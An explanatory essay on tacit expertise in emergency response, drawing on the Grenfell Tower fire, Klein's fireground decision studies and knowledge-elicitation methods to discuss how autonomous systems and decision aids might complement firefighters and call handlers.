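# Designing autonomous systems to complement tacit expertise in emergency response

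## What is tacit expertise, and which machines are joining emergency work?

Tacit expertise is skill and knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Emergency responders depend on it. A firefighter judges from smoke and heat that a room is about to ignite, a call handler hears that something is wrong with a caller's breathing, and a paramedic has the next instrument ready before a partner asks for it. Engineers are now building robots, drones and software for the same work, and must decide which tasks a machine should take on, which it should support, and which it should leave to people.

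### From the call to the scene

The first half-hour of the Grenfell Tower fire in London, on 14 June 2017, shows how emergency work is divided. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) reconstructs the response to the fire, which killed 72 people. At 00:54:29 Behailu Kebede, a tenant on the fourth floor, rang 999 to report a fire in his fridge. Pam Jones, a call handler in the London Fire Brigade's control room at Stratford, took the call. A call handler answers an emergency call, assesses it and records it for dispatch. Forty-five seconds after the call began, the control room sent three fire engines, and it added a fourth once staff realised that the building was a high-rise. In some services a separate dispatcher chooses and sends the crews while the call handler stays on the line, but in London that night the control room did both jobs.

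The first two engines arrived just before one o'clock. Michael Dowden, a watch manager, was the senior officer and so became the incident commander, the officer in charge of people, equipment and tactics at an emergency scene. Kebede told him the fire was in the kitchen of Flat 16 and nobody was still inside. Dowden sent a crew manager, Christopher Secrett, to set up a bridgehead (a forward base inside the building) two floors below the fire, and stayed outside to keep control of the whole scene. Two firefighters in breathing apparatus, Charles Batterbee and Daniel Brown, went up, broke open the door of the flat and searched it room by room with a hose and a thermal imaging camera.

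These people mentioned some of what they knew only in passing. Brien O'Keeffe, a watch manager with more than twenty years' service, arrived at 01:08, thought the fire had "a lot of energy", and advised Dowden to call for more engines. When Dowden wanted a jet of water aimed at the kitchen window from outside, Secrett advised against it over the radio, because the water could turn to steam and scald the two firefighters about to go in. Batterbee, at the kitchen door, found that the right technique was failing to cool the room. "It felt like there was something else going on," he said later. He guessed that the kitchen might connect to the room next door, but he checked that room and found no fire. Meanwhile, flames were climbing the outside of the tower, where he could not see them.

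### Knowing more than one can tell

Batterbee knew that something was wrong before he knew what it was. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory on cases like this. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the premise that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), explains how that can happen. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts, but she is aware of them only through their result, staying upright. She may have a mistaken theory of how she does it and still ride well. Polanyi called her attention to the whole performance "focal" and her reliance on its parts "subsidiary". He argued that the two exclude each other at any one moment. A player who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, loses the stroke.

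Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. He also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were. Polanyi considered medical diagnosis another example, since a student can learn the list of symptoms from a textbook but has to see patients to learn what the symptoms look like.

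Scholars disagree about whether people can put tacit knowledge into words. In *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, the management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka (1994) described a continuous exchange between tacit and explicit knowledge, in which organisations help to articulate what their individual members know. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, which looks back on some fifteen years of work in that tradition, places the two on a continuum, so that knowledge can be more or less tacit. In *Uncovering Tacit Knowledge*, Kothari, Bickford and colleagues (2011) contrast Polanyi's view that tacit knowledge is bound up with personal skill and very hard to articulate with Nonaka's view that people can convey a good part of it through metaphors, analogies and stories.

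The two are closer than this suggests. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that doing so makes the skill less tacit and can help in training. But he denied that a list of the parts ever amounts to the skill, because the learner still has to find the knack of combining them, which no instructor can convey in words. The main question, then, is whether a novice or a machine that has a written list of the cues also has the ability. The answer may depend on the piece of knowledge. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a distinction between strong tacit knowledge, which nobody can express, and weak tacit knowledge, which people could express but normally leave unsaid. Secrett's warning about steam was weak tacit knowledge, since he put it into words as soon as he needed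 to. O'Keeffe's sense of the fire's "energy" is harder to classify.

The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), which writes guidance for British fire services, describes some command decisions as so automatic that commanders find it hard to give reasons for them afterwards. NFCC's *The foundation for incident command* (2024) distinguishes these conditioned reactions from recognition-primed decisions, in which an expert recognises a familiar type of situation and acts on the first workable option. Some evidence also suggests that tacit knowledge separates good performance from bad. Kothari and colleagues cite a study by Herbig and colleagues of nurses facing hypothetical emergencies. The nurses who coped had about as much explicit knowledge as those who did not, but the two groups differed markedly in the tacit knowledge they used. Because the emergencies were hypothetical, the study is limited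 as evidence about skill under pressure.

### Situation awareness

Responders use much of their tacit skill to work out what is going on. The result is usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. British guidance calls these three levels information gathering, understanding and anticipation.

A building close to collapse gives an example of perception, understanding and anticipation. Fire Engineering's *Situational Awareness on the Fireground* lists warning signs such as interior doors that will not close, gaps where the walls meet the floor, and smoke coming through brickwork. Perception is noticing that a door sticks. Understanding is recognizing that it sticks because the failing structure has shifted its frame, not because the door is old. Anticipation is expecting the floor or wall to give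 way, and telling the officer in time to get the crew out.

A failure at a lower level of awareness affects the levels above it. At Grenfell, the crew inside could not see the flames outside, so they could not work out how the falling debris and the heat were related. Dowden could see the outside of the building, but when he called for more engines he still believed the fire was confined to Flat 16, so he did not consider whether residents should still be advised to stay in their homes. NFCC names two habits of mind that make such errors likely: tunnel vision, where attention fixes on one part of the scene, and confirmation bias, where a commander disregards information that does not fit the current picture. Both come from the mental models that make experts fast. A model built from past incidents directs attention to what usually matters, and so away from everything else.

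No single person knows everything about an emergency, either. Under NFCC's *Situational awareness* guidance, fire control commanders should keep track of every ongoing incident and each further call, while the officer at the scene watches one fire. The handover between them is easy to get wrong. When a station manager rang the Stratford control room at 01:02 to ask about the Grenfell calls, the member of staff who answered had not taken them and could not give him the details.

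### The machines

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, chooses and acts on some part of a task without step-by-step human control. A decision aid is software that alerts, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision. The thermal imaging camera in Flat 16 was neither, because it only displayed heat and the two firefighters did the rest. A robot that an operator steers by joystick from the street is a remote tool, not an autonomous system. A drone may hold its position in the wind automatically while its pilot decides where to look, so it makes more sense to ask which of a machine's functions are autonomous than whether the machine is.

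Ground robots go where a person would be in danger. *Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Public Realm* (Duca, Russo and Sangermano, 2024) describes them as typically carrying items or performing tasks in smoke-filled or collapsing buildings. Drones mostly provide a view from above. Duca and colleagues also expect that autonomous systems combining data from several sources will speed up the search for people under debris or in floods and identify the safest approach.

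The other machines are software. Call-handling software can transcribe an emergency caller's words, prompt the next question or flag a likely condition such as cardiac arrest. Triage aids rank patients by urgency, and diagnostic aids suggest what is wrong with an individual patient. Fire-prediction software estimates where a wildfire will spread or how close a room is to flashover, when nearly everything in the room ignites at once.

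Many prototypes exist, but it is less clear how far these machines have reached everyday work. NFCC's *Situational awareness* guidance for incident commanders lists drones and robots as sources of information, alongside site plans, witnesses and closed-circuit television. It adds that pictures are useful only if people at the incident can access the downlink. The guidance places these machines within normal practice in Britain, but does not show how often crews use them. For decision aids, Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, conclude that adoption is still limited at the tactical level, where the first officers on scene work. The studies they cite for this date from 2018 and 2020, so the conclusion may understate recent change. Their explanation, which does not depend on those dates, is that many designers assume a commander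 who gathers information, draws up options and compares them, while experienced responders seldom work like that.

Duca and colleagues report that robots and autonomous systems fall short of their promise in realistic trials, citing only a 2021 paper on a robot's design and simulation. They also mention that in San Francisco, driverless vehicles that were not part of the emergency response have blocked scenes, interfered with fire equipment and delayed crews.

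### Replacing, assisting and complementing

People who argue about these machines often have different aims. One is to replace a person, so that the machine does the task instead. The case for replacement is strongest where the task could kill someone. The machine need not be more skilful, because sending a clumsy robot into a collapsing building may be better than having a good firefighter buried in it. Duca and colleagues add that an autonomous system could be fairer, because it could allocate help by a central policy rather than by the beliefs of whoever is on the scene. But they also point out that official databases may leave out irregular migrants, so a system that relied on those databases could overlook people in a building that a firefighter would have thought to search.

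Replacing human rescuers with machines can also remove parts of the job that nobody had listed. A rescuer who reaches a trapped person reassures them as well as helping them get out, and Duca and colleagues count the loss of that human contact as a drawback of rescue by machine. They weigh it against the relief of a victim whom only a machine could have reached.

A machine assists a person when the person keeps the task and does it better, faster or more safely with the machine's help. The same device can assist one person and replace another. For example, a drone that inspects a roof replaces the firefighter who would have climbed up to look, and assists the commander who is waiting for the findings.

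Complementarity means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Let *H* be the person's score alone, *M* the machine's score alone and *T* their score together. Assistance requires only that *T* is greater than *H*, while complementarity also requires that *T* is greater than *M*.

Invented figures can illustrate why the difference between assistance and complementarity matters. Suppose a call handler recognises 70 of 100 cardiac arrests, the software recognises 85, and the handler using the software recognises 80. The software has assisted the handler, but the two together do worse than the software alone, probably because the handler overruled some correct alerts. On this measure, it would be better to let the software raise the alarm by itself. If the two together recognised 90, it would be better to keep both. A trial that compares people with and without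 an aid can therefore establish assistance, but it must also test the machine alone to establish complementarity. Counting recognised arrests is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out false alarms and the handler's work of calming the caller and talking them through chest compressions.

### Why responders are unusual users

A loan officer who doubts a computer's recommendation can usually look at the file again or ask a colleague, but responders often cannot. Batterbee and Brown signed out of the bridgehead at 01:04 and had stopped using their breathing apparatus by 01:29, after its low-air alarms forced them to leave the flat. Within those 25 minutes they had to find the fire, fight it and make sense of a room that was not cooling. They would have had to take in any advice from a machine between those tasks.

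The information is also poor, including what comes from computers. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the brigade's database entry for the tower gave the wrong number of floors, contained no plans of the building and had an empty box under "tactical plan". The crews did not have the electronic fob for the front door, and a resident let them in. Software that used those records would have repeated their errors, and might have made them harder to notice than an empty box.

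Experts have the least experience with rare events, so help would be most valuable there. Dowden had had no training in how the tower's refurbishment materials would behave in a fire, according to the BBC's *Grenfell*, a summary of the Inquiry's findings, and the chairman held that he was not to blame for not knowing how to respond. Kern and colleagues describe a similar problem at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, in 2013. The visible signs fitted an ordinary building fire, so the crews attacked it, as is routine. The ammonium nitrate stored there then detonated and killed several of them. A machine that learns from past incidents also has the fewest examples of rare events, so a designer cannot assume that it will make up for a person's inexperience.

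The user is also in physical danger. Batterbee felt his arms and the back of his neck begin to burn while he was still trying to work out what the fire was doing. NFCC notes that stress and fatigue take up part of the mental capacity a commander needs to make sense of the scene, and Kern and colleagues warn that a system that presents large amounts of raw data can add to the load. An alert that would briefly irritate an office worker can distract a firefighter from watching the ceiling.

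## How do experienced responders decide, and when is their intuition reliable?

Before the 1980s, psychologists mostly studied decisions by giving people unfamiliar problems in a laboratory. They often treated a good decision as one in which the decision maker lists the options, scores each on criteria such as cost and risk, and picks the highest total. Fire officers rarely have time for that. In 1985 a small Ohio research company led by the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn what officers do instead. The US Army funded the work because it wanted to build decision aids for its own commanders. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports the results.

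### The fireground study

The researchers interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. The officers averaged 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12. Each described an incident that had been hard to command, and the interviewers then went back through it with him to find the decision points, the moments when he could have acted differently. The officers described 32 incidents, 29 of them fires, with a total of 156 decision points.

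Klein and colleagues sorted these decisions by how the officer had reached them. They kept a fire at an oil pumping station separate because it was far outside the local officers' experience.

| How the officer decided | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
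| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers therefore compared options at under 12 per cent of the decision points. (Elsewhere Klein and colleagues report 16 comparisons instead of 18, which makes little difference.) This was less often than the researchers had expected. They had guessed that officers under pressure would narrow the choice to two options and compare those, a hypothesis they considered radical. Many officers said they had not made a decision at all.

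The comparisons that did occur were simple. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, using either the remaining side rails or a ladder. He chose the ladder because it was safer, and considered nothing else. The officers estimated that they made 78 per cent of all the decisions in less than a minute. Those estimates exclude the time they spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues came to see as often the most important part.

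### The recognition-primed decision, step by step

Klein and colleagues built their recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. An officer arrives with goals, takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof, and has some idea of what is causing them. Together these match a type of situation he already knows, usually a blend of many similar fires. A particular past incident guided the officer in only three of the 127 cases. In one of them, a billboard above a burning building reminded the officer of another that had fallen, and he moved the crowd back.

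The match gives the officer expectations about what will happen next and a list of possible actions, starting with the most typical. If he has time, he tests the first action by imagining his crew carrying it out. He then orders it, adjusts it, or drops it and moves on to the next.

During a rescue from a highway overpass, a commander considered his options one at a time, without comparing them with each other. A woman had jumped and was hanging, semi-conscious, on the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The usual tool was a harness that fastens from the front, but she was lying face down. The commander imagined turning her over and realised that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined fastening the harness from behind and realised that this would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawbacks, and he could not think of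 another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily from the back, and sent for it. All this took less than a minute.

The decision was not perfect. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through this one and fell, fortunately into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. A rope around her wrists would have held her better, but the commander thought of it only afterwards. The economist Herbert Simon had already used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. Klein and colleagues added that an expert's first idea is often good enough because it comes from experience. The drawback, as the overpass rescue shows, is that a better option may not come to mind in time.

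The expectations matter most when events contradict them. In the study's best-known case, a captain led his crew into a house, found flames at the back and sprayed them with water, which had little effect. The room was unusually quiet and unusually hot, and he could feel the heat because he habitually left his ear flaps open. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement.

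The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he reacted because the heat, the noise and the effect of water did not fit together as they had in the house fires he knew. Like the captain, an officer who notices such a mismatch can tell that the fire is not the kind he assumed without knowing what kind it is. Batterbee had a similar feeling in the kitchen at Grenfell and stayed to look for the cause.

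### Unfamiliar fires and large organisations

At the pumping station, a tank ruptured in midwinter and the burning oil sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns. They had no water on site, very little foam and, at first, no clear commander. "Our heads were like stone," one officer said. They argued fiercely over each step, spent the whole third day planning, and took a week to contain the fire. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see immediately what to do.

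Officers made 10 of the 22 decisions at this fire (45 per cent) by recognition, compared with 87 per cent at the other incidents. One possible explanation is that the fire didn't match any type they knew. Another is that they made many of these decisions in groups, where people may compare options simply because different members propose different ones.

A later study followed people who also worked in a large organisation but knew their job well. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied 17 commanders, with a median of 24 years' experience, during a month of forest fires that occupied some 4,000 people. Two observers lived in the camps for eight days, and one of them interviewed the commanders again three and five months later.

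These commanders compared options at 49 of 110 decision points, far more often than the city officers had, and compared competing explanations of what was happening at another five. The other 56 (51 per cent) were recognition-primed decisions. Even among experts, the share of recognition depends on the kind of problem. Most of the decisions about organisation, such as negotiating for scarce crews, involved comparison, while recognition was more common in decisions about a commander's own speciality.

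One of the wildland cases also shows how planning can prepare for a quick decision. A supervisor was working with 80 people on a steep ridge when the smoke began to lift and the fire picked up. His radio link was about to go down temporarily, so he spent 20 to 30 minutes checking the wind, questioning his lookouts and briefing the crews on an escape route to a creek. When two reports of smoke on their side of the ridge came in, he immediately ordered everyone down the hill. He could act on recognition because he had already deliberated. He also depended on what other people could see. Taynor and colleagues found that commanders relied on information passed on by word of mouth in 88 per cent of the decisions.

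### How far the interviews can be trusted

Klein and colleagues presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof of the model. They were right to be cautious, because the officers were recalling past events. The captain described the basement fire ten years after it happened, and the study contains two versions of it. In one, the floor collapses within a minute of the crew's getting out. In the other, the captain is still inside looking for a man he believes is missing, and escapes through a window as the floor of the next room gives way.

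The decision points were partly the researchers' inference. Officers often could not think of anything else they might have done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. If this produced at least two options, the moment counted as a decision. A stricter definition would have removed many cases where the officer saw only one course, and so reduced the share of decisions attributed to recognition. It is also hard to tell an officer who never considered an alternative from one who considered it briefly and forgot.

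The coding had no formal check of whether two people working separately would classify the same decision the same way. Instead, colleagues reread and questioned each analysis. The wildland study included this check on a sample of 18 decisions. Its two coders agreed in 94 per cent of cases on how the commander chose an action, and in 89 per cent on whether he had recognised the situation.

Some of the likely errors, though, would overstate how often officers deliberate. The researchers asked for difficult incidents, which should have involved more deliberation than routine work. They also looked first for signs that an officer had compared options, and accepted another account only when they found none. In the wildland study, 38 per cent of the decisions discussed at the fire combined instant recognition with an automatic response, against 23 per cent of those discussed months later. The difference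 was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that people forget deliberating and remember only a hunch.

The most serious gap is that nobody tested whether the decisions were correct. An officer who orders his crew out because of a bad feeling will talk about it for years if the floor collapses, but may never mention it if the house stays standing. The basement fire shows that such a feeling can be right, but estimating how often it is would require a count of both outcomes.

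### Cameras at real incidents

British researchers later avoided the problem of distant memories by filming commanders at work. For *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders from six fire and rescue services and recorded 33 real incidents, including house fires, a coach crash and storm damage. Within 24 hours, each commander watched the footage and explained what they had been thinking.

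Two of the researchers, both experienced fire officers, coded each stretch of activity as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. On three sample excerpts, their sequences agreed more than 95 per cent of the time. British guidance at the time expected commanders to assess, plan and then act, but in 27 of the 33 incidents the first move from assessment was straight to action. In the commanders' first filmed incidents, an average of 78 per cent of the moves out of assessment skipped planning. A typical incident had about 41 periods of assessment, 17 of action and fewer than six of explicit planning.

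Commanders tended to go from looking to acting without planning in between, and this was much the same whether or not the incident was urgent. They did it even when they had plenty of time, as at a crash where the trapped driver was stable or a closed street under a damaged roof. This complicates the common view that commanders skip planning because they have no time.

These results fit the recognition-primed model but do not confirm every part of it. If experience drives recognition, more experienced commanders should go directly to action more often, but they did not. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues point out that nearly all the commanders went directly to action so often that a correlation would be hard to detect. But once they had formed a plan, commanders with more years in their current role were more likely to carry it out immediately instead of reassessing the scene.

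The researchers also saw little sign of commanders anticipating how the incident would develop, whereas Klein's officers described imagining a rescue before ordering it. Commanders may do this silently, so that a camera cannot record it, or people may add some of it when they tell the story. The footage is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Neither Cohen-Hatton and colleagues nor Klein's team assessed whether the decisions were good.

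### Training commanders to check their first idea

Acting on recognition is dangerous when one strong cue makes a commander overlook another. For example, a report of people trapped in a house prompts a commander to send a crew in. But if the smoke also suggests a backdraft, an explosion that occurs when air reaches a fire starved of oxygen, the crew may need to do something else first. Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, tested whether commanders could learn to notice such conflicts without deciding more slowly.

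About half of the commanders received standard training. The others learned to ask themselves three questions, called decision controls, before acting: why they were doing this, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits justified the risks. Both kinds of training lasted about an hour. The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents with scripted surprises, such as a failed water supply.

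In the first experiment, 46 commanders handled a house fire, a road crash and a burning skip in virtual reality. The second used the same incidents on a training ground, with real crews and ten commanders. In the third, 24 commanders responded to a building the researchers had set alight. Commanders with standard training tended to go straight from assessment to action in all three settings, as they had at real incidents. Those who had learned the decision controls were much more likely to form an explicit plan first.

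The commanders using the controls also anticipated more often than the standard group. In virtual reality they did so about 12 times on average, compared with five, and at the live fire about five times, compared with one. The difference on the training ground was small and not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how fast they responded to the surprises. However, at the live fire the commanders using the controls took 2.7 seconds on average and the others 1.5, and in a test with 24 people, a real delay of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

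It is less certain that the training improved the commanders' thinking. The researchers told one group to put their goals and expectations into words, then measured planning largely by what people said, so some of the effect may be that this group talked more. The virtual-reality tests began within an hour of the training, so they cannot show whether the habit lasts. Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of better decisions or communication. They do make a good argument that a crew can share a plan only if the commander makes it explicit.

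British guidance now includes the same three questions, which it calls decision controls. NFCC's *Decision-making* accepts that a commander may go directly from the situation to an action, but asks the commander to apply the controls beforehand where feasible, or as soon as possible afterwards. It also warns of the opposite problem, decision inertia, in which an uncertain commander keeps deliberating because every choice seems likely to end badly.

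### When to trust an intuition

None of these researchers scored the decisions, so assessing reliability requires a different kind of evidence. Klein studied the question with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement. They agreed on more than they had expected, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) proposes two conditions for trusting a person's intuition.

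The first condition is a regular environment, with stable links between cues that a person can pick up and what happens next. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as poker does, but the odds are stable and good players learn them. The second condition is long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a physician who felt patients' tongues for early signs of typhoid and was often right. He had plenty of practice, but the feedback misled him because he was spreading the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

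People can feel sure of their intuitions even in a field where nobody could have learned to have good ones. A commander's certainty is therefore weak evidence that an intuition is right, unless one also knows how the commander could have acquired the skill.

Kahneman and Klein also identified two situations in which an algorithm tends to do better than a person. In one, the cues are too weak for people to find or use consistently. In the other, the cues are so reliable that the remaining errors come mostly from lapses of attention. Much emergency work falls between these two situations, and some parts of it meet the conditions for reliable intuition while others do not.

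**A house fire** comes closest to meeting both conditions. When water reaches the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At a burning plastics factory, an officer Klein studied waited for that change, did not see it, and correctly concluded that the fire was deeper inside. Officers with decades of service have seen hundreds of house fires and have often learned within minutes whether they read them correctly. But British officers now get less practice because fire services attend fewer incidents than they used to. Unfamiliar building materials can also stop the usual cues from predicting what a fire will do, as the cladding did at Grenfell.

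An experienced officer at an ordinary house fire therefore has little need for software that proposes tactics. Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that commanders under time pressure would ignore aids that offered options, or do worse with them, but would benefit from aids that improved their awareness of the situation. They had not tested this, but their cases make it plausible. The captain above the basement lacked a temperature reading from the floor below, not a list of tactics. A sensor or drone could extend his skill by supplying cues from places he cannot see, and a less experienced officer might also benefit from a prompt when the smoke has not changed by the expected time.

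In a cardiac arrest call, the cues are fairly regular but reach the call handler second-hand. A person in cardiac arrest is unresponsive and does not breathe normally, but may gasp for some minutes, and a frightened caller may report this as breathing. Handlers can learn to hear the difference if they find out afterwards which patients were in arrest. They often do not find out, because the call ends when the crew arrives and they move on to the next one. A handler who misses an arrest may therefore never know it, and can become more confident while continuing to miss similar ones.

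Call handlers get little feedback on their decisions, but software can be given more. Developers can train it on thousands of recorded calls matched to what the ambulance crews found, including outcomes the handlers never heard about. Software also doesn't tire during a shift. It is therefore reasonable to try having it listen to calls alongside the handler. But the service could also use the same records to tell handlers how their calls turned out, which would improve their intuition directly. It would make sense to compare the software with this cheaper option as well as with current practice.

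In a rare chemical incident, the environment may be regular enough for reliable intuition because chemicals behave predictably, but few commanders meet the same substance often enough to learn from it. Some do have the relevant skill. At a chemical plant, one of Klein's officers cooled the storage tanks with water, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were safe, and only then switched to foam to smother the fire. A novice might have used both at once and diluted the foam. The crews at the pumping station knew they were lost, which at least led them to call for help.

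Emergencies that only look familiar are more dangerous, like the fire at the fertiliser depot in West, Texas. A machine could help there without having learned from similar fires. It could check the address against a register of stored chemicals and tell the commander, before the crew went near, that the building held ammonium nitrate. If the register were accurate, that fact could keep the commander from mistaking the fire for a familiar type. In a slower emergency like the pumping-station fire, commanders have days to decide but no familiar type to rely on. Software that sets out options and their likely consequences might also help there, as might a quick way to reach someone who has fought such a fire.

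## How can researchers draw out what experts cannot readily say?

A designer who wants to supply officers with missing cues has to know which cues they use. Klein and colleagues found that asking officers directly revealed little. They had expected to hear about difficult decisions, but the officers rarely felt they had decided anything.

Asking experts for rules is not much better. The rule that everyone should leave a building when the roof is about to collapse is useless to anyone who cannot tell when that is about to happen. Klein and colleagues looked for rules that a complete novice could follow safely without understanding the situation, and found none.

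Asking experts about a different tactic can draw out the unstated knowledge behind a rule that looks simple. At an ordinary house fire, one officer sent a crew in through the building to attack the seat of the fire, where it was mainly burning. He explained this choice only when the interviewers asked about taking the hose around the back and breaking some windows instead. That might have been faster, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. He added that it could still be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if neighbouring buildings were in danger.

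Experts who say they cannot explain a judgment may still be able to tell interviewers a lot about how they make it. An officer who cooled storage tanks at a chemical plant said, "I know when the tanks are cool enough but I couldn't tell you how". He could not give a formula, but he did name several cues. He looked for heat waves and for swelling in the metal, listened to the water hitting the sides, and felt the larger tanks with his hand.

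Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide while they work. In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore distinguish it from an ordinary semi-structured interview by its purpose of identifying the knowledge that expertise in a particular task requires. It can uncover, for example, how experts make sense of data, manage risk and recover from mistakes (Simons and Richards, 2023). Militello (2026) looks back on more than thirty years of her own work on these methods.

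### The critical decision method

Klein's team developed the best-known of these interviews, the critical decision method, for its fireground study. The interviewer takes an expert back through one difficult incident to find the cues and judgements behind each decision. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) sets out the procedure. The method has since spread to health care and the military, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. In 2026, researchers used it to study police call handling.

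The interviewer and the expert begin by choosing an incident that a less experienced person might have handled badly. Klein and MacGregor look for incidents that stretched the expert's skill but did not exceed it. Experts do routine work automatically, so they have little to report about it, and when a problem is completely unfamiliar, they are novices too. Klein and MacGregor also welcome incidents that contain mistakes.

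Recent incidents are preferable, usually from the previous three months, but researchers cannot always get them. Of the 32 incidents in the fireground study, 11 had happened within three months of the interview and another 11 more than three years before it. Choosing the expert can be just as difficult. Senior people may be too busy, rank does not always reflect skill, and some of the most capable people dislike talking about their work.

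Next, the expert tells the whole story without interruption, from the alarm to the end of the incident. The interviewer may ask for a brief clarification but saves the main questions for later. This lets the expert decide what was important, and Klein and colleagues found that it also made officers more cooperative, since the interviewer was listening rather than interrogating them.

The story usually jumps about, so the interviewer then goes back over it to build a timeline of what happened, how long each part took and what the expert knew at each moment. The fire service's incident report can sometimes supply clock times. Many experts also draw a map. Going through the events again from a different point in time, a technique psychologists developed for questioning eyewitnesses, can bring back more detail.

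Once the timeline is complete, the interviewer marks the decision points and asks about each in turn. Questions about cues cover what information the expert had, where it came from and how much the expert trusted it. Questions about goals cover what the expert was trying to achieve and when that changed. In one of the fireground interviews, for instance, an officer found a fire in the laundry chute of an apartment building and sent a hose to the second floor to stop it from above. Then he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured the flames reaching the top of the chute and spreading along the fourth-floor corridor, so he gave up on containing the fire and called for more crews to get people out. The front stairs had hardly mattered before, but now he had to keep them clear. A list of his orders would not show that the smoke prompted his call for more crews.

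The last questions are "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the expert had not acted, or what a less experienced officer might have done. Klein and MacGregor found the first especially useful with wildland firefighters because the answers revealed what the commanders had been expecting. The second can uncover knowledge that an expert considers too obvious to mention, as the question about the back windows did.

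A fireground interview took about two hours. Klein's team recorded each one and preferred to send two interviewers, because a single interviewer struggled to follow the story and build the timeline at the same time.

### From white smoke to a warning

The plastics factory fire, where an officer waited for the smoke to change colour, shows what a designer can learn from such an interview. Crews arrived on a Sunday evening to find the front of a two-storey building alight. A larger section stood behind it, hidden from the street. The officer aimed his hoses at what seemed to be the seat of the fire. After about 30 seconds without white smoke, he began to worry that he did not know where the seat was.

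Training material often tells officers to make sure their water is reaching the seat of the fire. The interview also shows how one officer could tell whether it was.

| Part of the judgement | What the interview supplies | What a designer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The colour of the smoke | Whether a camera can judge it in the dark and through spray |
| Expected change | The smoke turns whitish when water reaches the seat | Whether this holds for other materials and buildings |
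| Time limit | 30 to 60 seconds | How long the change takes at recorded fires |
| Meaning of no change | The fire is probably deeper inside | How often there is another cause, such as weak water pressure |

A designer could turn this into a simple warning. If the smoke has not whitened within a set time after the water is turned on, the software suggests checking where the fire is. A 30-second limit gives an earlier warning, but it causes a false alarm at any fire where the smoke takes 45 seconds to change. A 60-second limit avoids that false alarm but delays the warning by half a minute when the officer really is attacking the wrong place. The interview cannot settle which limit is better, but it does identify what to measure: how long the smoke takes to whiten.

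The evidence is better for the white smoke cue than for the limit of 30 to 60 seconds. The officer at the chemical plant also used white smoke to judge whether his crews were close to the core of the fire, but he gave no figure. The time limit comes only from the factory fire, and Klein and colleagues' material on that fire is inconsistent. Their analysis includes the officer's worry about the smoke, but their narrative does not. In the narrative, the crews had largely put out the fire at the front, and the captain's first clue came when he climbed onto the roof and his driver's voice sounded very far away. Both versions could be true, since an officer may notice several things. But the interview took place within a month of the fire, so interviewing an officer soon after an incident does not guarantee a consistent account.

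### Watching, thinking aloud and other methods

Critics of retrospective interviews often prefer think-aloud protocols, in which experts describe what they are thinking while they work. This leaves less time for forgetting, but Klein and MacGregor note that experts do familiar tasks so quickly and automatically that they have little to report. Putting a wordless judgement into words can also distort it. The method is also hard to use in emergencies, because researchers cannot schedule an unusual fire and a commander needs to keep talking to the crews.

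Researchers can watch experts work, so the experts don't have to explain what they know. Klein's team rode along to a few fires and understood the work better for it, but serious incidents were too rare to justify keeping observers on call. A busy hospital offers more opportunities. Vankipuram, Ghaemmaghami and Patel observed 30 cases at a major trauma centre and compared what the clinicians did with the standard procedure. Both experts and novices departed from it. The experts mostly did so to adapt it to the case, whereas most of the novices' departures were errors.

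Software that flags every departure from protocol would treat an expert's improvement and a beginner's mistake alike. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know why the person departed from protocol, and often has to ask.

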